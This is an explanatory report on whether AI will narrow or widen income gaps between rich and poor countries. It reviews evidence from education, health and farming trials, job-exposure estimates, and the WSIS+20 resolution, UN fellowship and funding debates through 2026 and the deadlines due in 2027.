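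The argument that AI can reduce inequality between countries is strongest on price. The World Bank notes that the cost of using advanced models has fallen considerably and that developers can download and modify many others for free, including DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A local company can build on these without a large research budget. DeepSeek, which Liu and colleagues describe as a cheaper alternative, drew 56 per cent of its traffic from middle-income countries in April 2025, although this figure includes China, its home market.

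Open models also let a country keep sensitive data within its borders. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. The supply of open models is not guaranteed either. The World Bank calls the present conditions "a closing window" because the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

### What happens when people use it

Poor countries may gain more from AI because it supplies expertise that is scarce there. A chatbot could help a student who has no good teacher or private tutor much more than a student who has both. Usage patterns are consistent with this. In April 2025, the few people who used ChatGPT in low-income countries visited it about 12 times a month, compared with 8 in high-income countries, and stayed longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT substitutes for costly tutors, textbooks and professional advice.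 But they also suggest that only the most motivated people overcome the barriers to using it, in which case later users would benefit less.

Trials provide better evidence. In one in Ghana, students practised mathematics for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months with Rori, an AI tutor that works by text message on basic phones and doesn't need a fast connection. According to the World Bank, they gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars per student. That would be very good value if it held up across a school system.

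The UN panel describes a randomised trial in Türkiye in which nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave guided hints, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version raised them by 127 per cent. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed when the researchers later tested them. The tutoring version reduced this harm, but the panel does not report that it left students better off. The ordinary chatbot is also the kind of AI that spreads without a ministry or charity designing lessons around it.

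A randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities found that mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS knew more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel credits the results partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. A country without such a network would not get the same benefit from the same software.

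Other tools have worked poorly in new countries, so countries with equal access to AI can still benefit unequally. One tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. A model built in Britain to sort suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Vietnam, and an eye-screening tool rejected over a fifth of the photographs nurses took because of the lighting in their clinics. Adaptation can help. One national health app's assistant sorted patients with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a comparable foreign product.

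Nuru, a phone app that works offline, was better than agricultural extension officers at diagnosing a diseased leaf. This shows that a phone can recognise the disease, but not whether a farmer with a diseased crop can afford the treatment and sells more at harvest.

More direct evidence of financial effects comes from the Indian state of Telangana, where farmers changed their plans after receiving AI weather forecasts. Some raised their spending by as much as a third, while others saved up to $560. But higher spending leads to higher income only if the season turns out well.

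This evidence needs some discounting because successful pilots get more attention than failures. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Bank concludes that definitive evidence of faster growth, better jobs or better services at scale "is hard to find".

### From gains to national income

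Economists lack direct evidence on incomes, so they estimate how many jobs AI could affect. According to *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the press release for a World Bank report published that year, generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing economies at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. It could meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries.

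The Bank presents this as good news, and for workers in poor countries it mostly is. The effect on the income gap is less clear, because automation also raises output and rich countries have three times as much work to automate. The estimates also cover only potential benefits, based on the work a job involves, and those benefits depend on someone using AI to do that work.

As a rough calculation, suppose workers in the jobs that AI could improve use it at the same rate as the general population in Microsoft's data. Then AI would be improving about 2.5 per cent of all jobs in developing countries (16.2 per cent of jobs times 15.4 per cent use), compared with 5.1 per cent in rich ones. The country groups don't match exactly, and office workers surely use AI more than average, so both percentages are too low. But if the ratio is about right, each improved job in a developing country would have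 to gain about twice as much, in percentage terms, just to stop the relative income gap from widening. That could happen in teaching or medicine, where expertise is scarcest, but no one has shown it across an economy.

The World Bank also projects that, if exposure and adoption stay at current levels, AI will raise productivity much less in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. The UN panel cites International Monetary Fund findings that these countries have lower job exposure to AI and weaker digital readiness. On present evidence, AI looks more likely to widen the income gap between countries than to narrow it, mainly because poorer countries are adopting it more slowly. This forecast depends heavily on exposure and adoption not changing, and governments can raise adoption. Preparation is uneven, however. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published AI strategies,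 but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

No one knows how large any widening would be. Forecasts in the UN panel's report range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to an output gain of 5 to 7 per cent. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel warns that the research focuses heavily on rich countries, large firms and formal work. It also warns that weak effects today do not rule out large ones later, because firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Electricity, for example, reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose.

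Trade and ownership could also widen the gap, even if developing countries adopted AI quickly. So far, ChatGPT has displaced far more work in high-income countries than elsewhere, and employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But countries that export call-centre and back-office services already face pressure. When a London company replaces a foreign call centre with software, incomes fall in the country where the centre operated, however widely people there use AI. Firms everywhere may also depend on a few suppliers for chips, cloud services and models, so part of what a Kenyan company gains from AI would go to shareholders abroad, though cheap open models limit how much those suppliers can charge.

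UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* takes its title from the Industrial Revolution, when parts of the West modernised and left many other regions far behind. UNDP offers the comparison as a warning and says that divergence is not inevitable. It may be hard to tell for some years whether countries are diverging. The UN panel expects the economic effects of AI to remain difficult to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access to data on how AI is used.

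## Who should pay for AI capacity, and what has been delivered

To catch up with the help of AI, poor countries need power lines, training and computing that let them use it well. Governments argued about who should pay for these when they negotiated the WSIS+20 resolution in 2025. They agreed to ask UN agencies to study the finance problem and organise AI training, but gave them no new money for either task.

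### What each side wanted

The Group of 77 and China (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, wanted new financial mechanisms to make up for low investment in digital infrastructure and skills. The United States opposed creating any. The European Union and others wanted governments to coordinate existing development finance and use it better. On AI, the G77 wanted stronger commitments on capacity-building and technology transfer, while the EU and others wanted WSIS to stay neutral between technologies and follow the Global Digital Compact's approach to AI. This account comes from *WSIS+20* (2025) by Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation that took part in the review. The American and G77 statements at the adoption on 17 December 2025 are consistent with it.

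The G77 appealed to "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental agreements that all countries share responsibility for a problem but rich ones should do more about it. Iraq, speaking for the group, said that omitting the principle ignored large differences in countries' capacities and resources, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a transcript of the meeting. India called the omission "a dangerous precedent". Developing countries could have cited the principle to argue that rich countries owe them finance for AI, rather than giving it as voluntary aid, though the principle would not have raised any money by itself.

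The American representative said that "more bureaucracy" would not spread the benefits of AI, and gave the proposed fellowship and research programme as an example. The United States also stressed intellectual property and wanted innovation to proceed on voluntary terms. It took a similar position at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Richardson (2026) reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that the American speaker, Katy Strickland, wanted governments to adopt AI themselves and to treat industry as a full partner.

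The European argument about neutrality has some merit, since action lines with broad titles like "infrastructure" have outlasted the technology of 2003. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some governments also feared an AI fellowship and a survey of UN training would duplicate existing work. That fear was reasonable, since the UN system reported 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

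IT for Change, the Indian organisation, asked the Assembly for levies on technology companies to fund digital infrastructure, and for every country to be free to tax digital services sold across borders. A levy would not depend on donors' annual budgets. But the governments of the companies' home countries would have to accept it, and the United States objected to much milder proposals at the same meeting.

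Money would not solve every access problem either. In the resolution, governments encourage technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse. A fund for buying advanced chips is also of little use to a country if suppliers cannot legally sell to it. The G77 thought the resolution's wording on economic sanctions was too weak, while the United States and Ukraine defended sanctions as legitimate.

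### From the first draft to the resolution

The *Zero Draft*, an early version of the UN General Assembly's resolution, would have asked the Secretary-General to create an AI research programme and a fellowship for officials. In paragraph 86 of the final text, governments instead call on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN's "capacity-building initiatives, identify potential gaps and address them", for example by "establishing an artificial intelligence capacity-building fellowship for government officials".

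| | Zero draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Secretary-General | The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |
| Main task | Create a research programme and a fellowship | Map existing work and fill gaps, including through a fellowship and research programmes |
| Stated aim | More AI researchers in the Global South; officials able to take part in global AI governance | Filling gaps, especially for developing countries |
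| Resources | "Within existing resources" | Existing UN capacities |
| Deadline | None | Report to the Global Dialogue in 2026 |
| Compute | Not in the AI section | International partnerships encouraged |

The change of addressee probably mattered most. The Working Group was set up in 2020 and has more than 50 UN bodies as members, with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. Its job is to share information and coordinate. When such a body is responsible for a fellowship, each agency can point to a course it already runs. But developing countries did gain a reporting deadline that the draft lacked and a new paragraph that mentions compute.

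That paragraph, number 85, is the closest the resolution comes to what Kenya later asked for at the Forum. In it, governments encourage international partnerships to train people, help countries develop AI models, and widen access to open models, "open training data and compute". They also promise to use existing UN and other mechanisms to build capacity in high-performance computing. But the paragraph does not commit them to join or fund any partnership, and it adds no money to the existing mechanisms. It gives ministries no claim to computing time, though an agency could cite it when asking a donor for some.

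Paragraph 67 covers finance for digital development in general. The UN General Assembly invites ITU and other agencies, "within existing resources", to set up an internal task force that will assess gaps and recommend ways to strengthen financial mechanisms for developing countries. It also invites the task force to monitor financial commitments. The G77 had asked for new mechanisms, but the General Assembly agreed to a study instead. New ones remain possible, because in the previous paragraph governments call on development banks and other funders to support developing countries through "existing and new mechanisms".

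Global Partners Digital reports that APC, the civil society network, criticised the arrangement for lacking a serious framework and leaving out expertise from outside the UN. Global Partners Digital was itself worried that people would doubt whether WSIS could do anything about persistent digital inequality. The resolution credits community networks with connecting remote areas, but Saudi Arabia recorded a reservation because ITU has no agreed definition of "community network".

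The paragraphs on AI and finance were almost final in the UN General Assembly's draft of 13 December, four days before adoption. Several delegations complained that the last stage of negotiation lacked transparency, but developing countries seem to have lost little at that stage on these two subjects. A more substantial late change weakened the wording on a dialogue among governments at the Internet Governance Forum, a separate UN meeting on Internet policy.

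The Secretariat estimated costs of $1,429,100, all for requests concerning the Internet Governance Forum, which the resolution made permanent. The Secretariat gave no cost for the AI fellowship, the mapping or the finance task force, and it warned that even the costed work depended on the UN having enough cash.

India joined the consensus but said commitments on finance, technology transfer and capacity-building "remain largely procedural and deferred to future assessments". But it thought the fellowship could be "a game-changer" for the Global South. Iran complained that governments had failed to turn development goals into concrete commitments. It also said the resolution was voluntary, and the United States said the resolution created no legal obligations.

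### The mapping and the fellowship

At least part of the mapping reached the Global Dialogue on time. The UN launched its AI Resource Hub, a website listing UN work on AI, at the Dialogue's plenary on 7 July 2026. Richardson, who attended, cites two figures from the mapping, 581 "AI-related mentions" and 508 tools in use. ITU presents the Hub's page on training and fellowships as a response to paragraph 86. The UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists new initiatives but omits both the mapping and the Hub, which suggests that neither was a prominent part of the event.

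A ministry cannot learn much about what is missing from a count of tools. According to Richardson, UN tools were still hard to find, duplication persisted, and agencies had not yet contributed all their material. ITU's page describes what the agencies offer but does not identify the countries or skills they fail to reach, which governments had also asked for.

The Artificial Intelligence for the Public Sector Fellowship is the scheme on ITU's page that best matches the resolution. It pays course fees for public officials and teaches them to understand AI systems, assess the risks and plan public services. UNESCO's AI Ethics Action Cohorts, also a close match, give officials from Africa and small island states six months of mentoring while they work on real problems of AI governance at home. Micronesia's regulator asked for something similar at the Forum.

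Other entries fit less well. The UN's disarmament research institute runs a fellowship for women diplomats who work on international security. UNDP's fellowship is for young data scientists, not officials. A project for Mongolian law enforcement began in 2023 and held its training in the first half of 2024, well before governments asked for the mapping.

ITU does not identify any of these as a new UN-wide fellowship, and it gives no total for places or for participants' countries. UNESCO has trained judges, prosecutors and court staff in more than 165 countries, but this could mean very few people in each. The clearest figure for places is 50, in a UNESCO leadership programme on intercultural dialogue that has AI as its 2026 theme. Each place comes with $10,000 in seed money. By July 2026 the mapping had produced a useful catalogue, but there was no good evidence that it had led to more officials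 being trained.

### The Secretary-General's fund

Governments had asked for ways to finance AI capacity-building before the WSIS+20 negotiations. The Global Digital Compact required the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to submit options, which he did in report A/79/966. He aimed for a minimum capacity in different regions to understand AI, adapt and build models for local needs, and join international research. He warned that progress was uneven despite many financing announcements over the previous year.

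All the options were voluntary. A voluntary fund avoids the argument over what rich countries owe, but it gets nothing if no one chooses to donate.

Guterres has since backed a $3 billion Global Fund on AI. UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026) reports that he called for it at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The money would go to skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. In his speech, which the UN published, he said $3 billion was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

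The $3 billion is small beside the $775 billion that the World Bank expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026. At that rate, they would invest $3 billion every day and a half. If the fund were split evenly among only the forty or so least developed countries, each would get about $75 million, roughly half the cost of Lithuania's planned supercomputing facility. The fund could pay for a lot of training and some shared computing, but not for a national supercomputer in every country that wants one.

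Guterres pressed for the fund again at the Global Dialogue in July. Later that month in Shanghai, he said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In late November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so finding donors will probably fall to his successor.

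A UN-supported network of centres for AI capacity-building, which Guterres announced at the Dialogue, is cheaper and has progressed faster. By 17 July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. Nominating a centre is easy, but its value to other countries will depend on how many of their people it trains and who pays for them to attend.

### What the Global Dialogue added

The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported broad agreement that countries need capacity as well as access to AI. They listed persistent gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions, and called sustained investment essential. These were their own observations, because the Dialogue is not a negotiation. The UN also counted more than 350 "commitments, announcements and initiatives" on a partnerships website linked to the event. That total mixes promises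 with publicity, so it is a poor measure of new help.

The UN lists four contributors to travel support for participants from developing countries: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. Slovakia's is the only national government on the list. Visas were another obstacle. African representatives complained that high refusal rates kept their experts away from such meetings.

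The strongest evidence in the Dialogue's favour is who attended. Guterres said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Even if such a country gets no funding, it can at least meet possible partners and learn what others are negotiating.

### The dispute over results

Critics of this process, which includes the WSIS Forum, mostly complain about money and follow-through. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that governments must back their commitments with finance and measurable progress (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that civil society groups, companies and academics also repeatedly raised the financing gap when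 they met in Geneva straight after the Dialogue.

Defenders point to benefits that cost little, chiefly the contacts people make at the Forum and the action lines, which many governments have used in their national strategies. Global Partners Digital, despite its doubts about finance, welcomed the road maps, targets and clearer roles for UN agencies. A small ministry can save effort by starting from agreed headings and a list of contacts. But the size of this benefit is hard to judge, because no one knows what those strategies would have looked like otherwise.

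The critics are right that very little money has followed, but much of their criticism is misdirected at the Forum, which has no power to negotiate commitments. Governments could have agreed on firmer financial terms in the General Assembly but chose a study instead.

### What is due in 2027

Most of the resolution's deadlines fall in 2027. Three of the reports go to CSTD, the UN commission that reviews progress on WSIS.

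| When in 2027 | What is due | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| CSTD's thirtieth session | Assessment of financing gaps, with recommendations | Internal task force set up by ITU |
| CSTD's thirtieth session | Road maps for the action lines, with possible targets and indicators | The agencies that look after each line |
| CSTD's thirtieth session | Review of how to measure digital development | Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development |
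| 3–4 May, New York | Second Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea |
| General Assembly's eighty-second session | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact | Member states, using a report by the Secretary-General |

UNGIS, the agencies' coordinating group, also had to present CSTD with a joint road map for WSIS and the Compact in 2026. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* page sets out the mandates for the joint road map, the action line road maps and the task force, but has no information on their progress.

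None of the 2027 reports is specifically about AI capacity. The resolution's only report on that subject was the mapping report due in July 2026. The G77 had also asked for regular reporting on digital divides and on how AI affects jobs, but the final text left both out. The agencies can still include AI in their road maps, which have to cover the whole resolution. They could start with the number of officials from each least developed country who complete AI training each year. The Resource Hub lacks this figure, but the agencies could take it from their own enrolment records.
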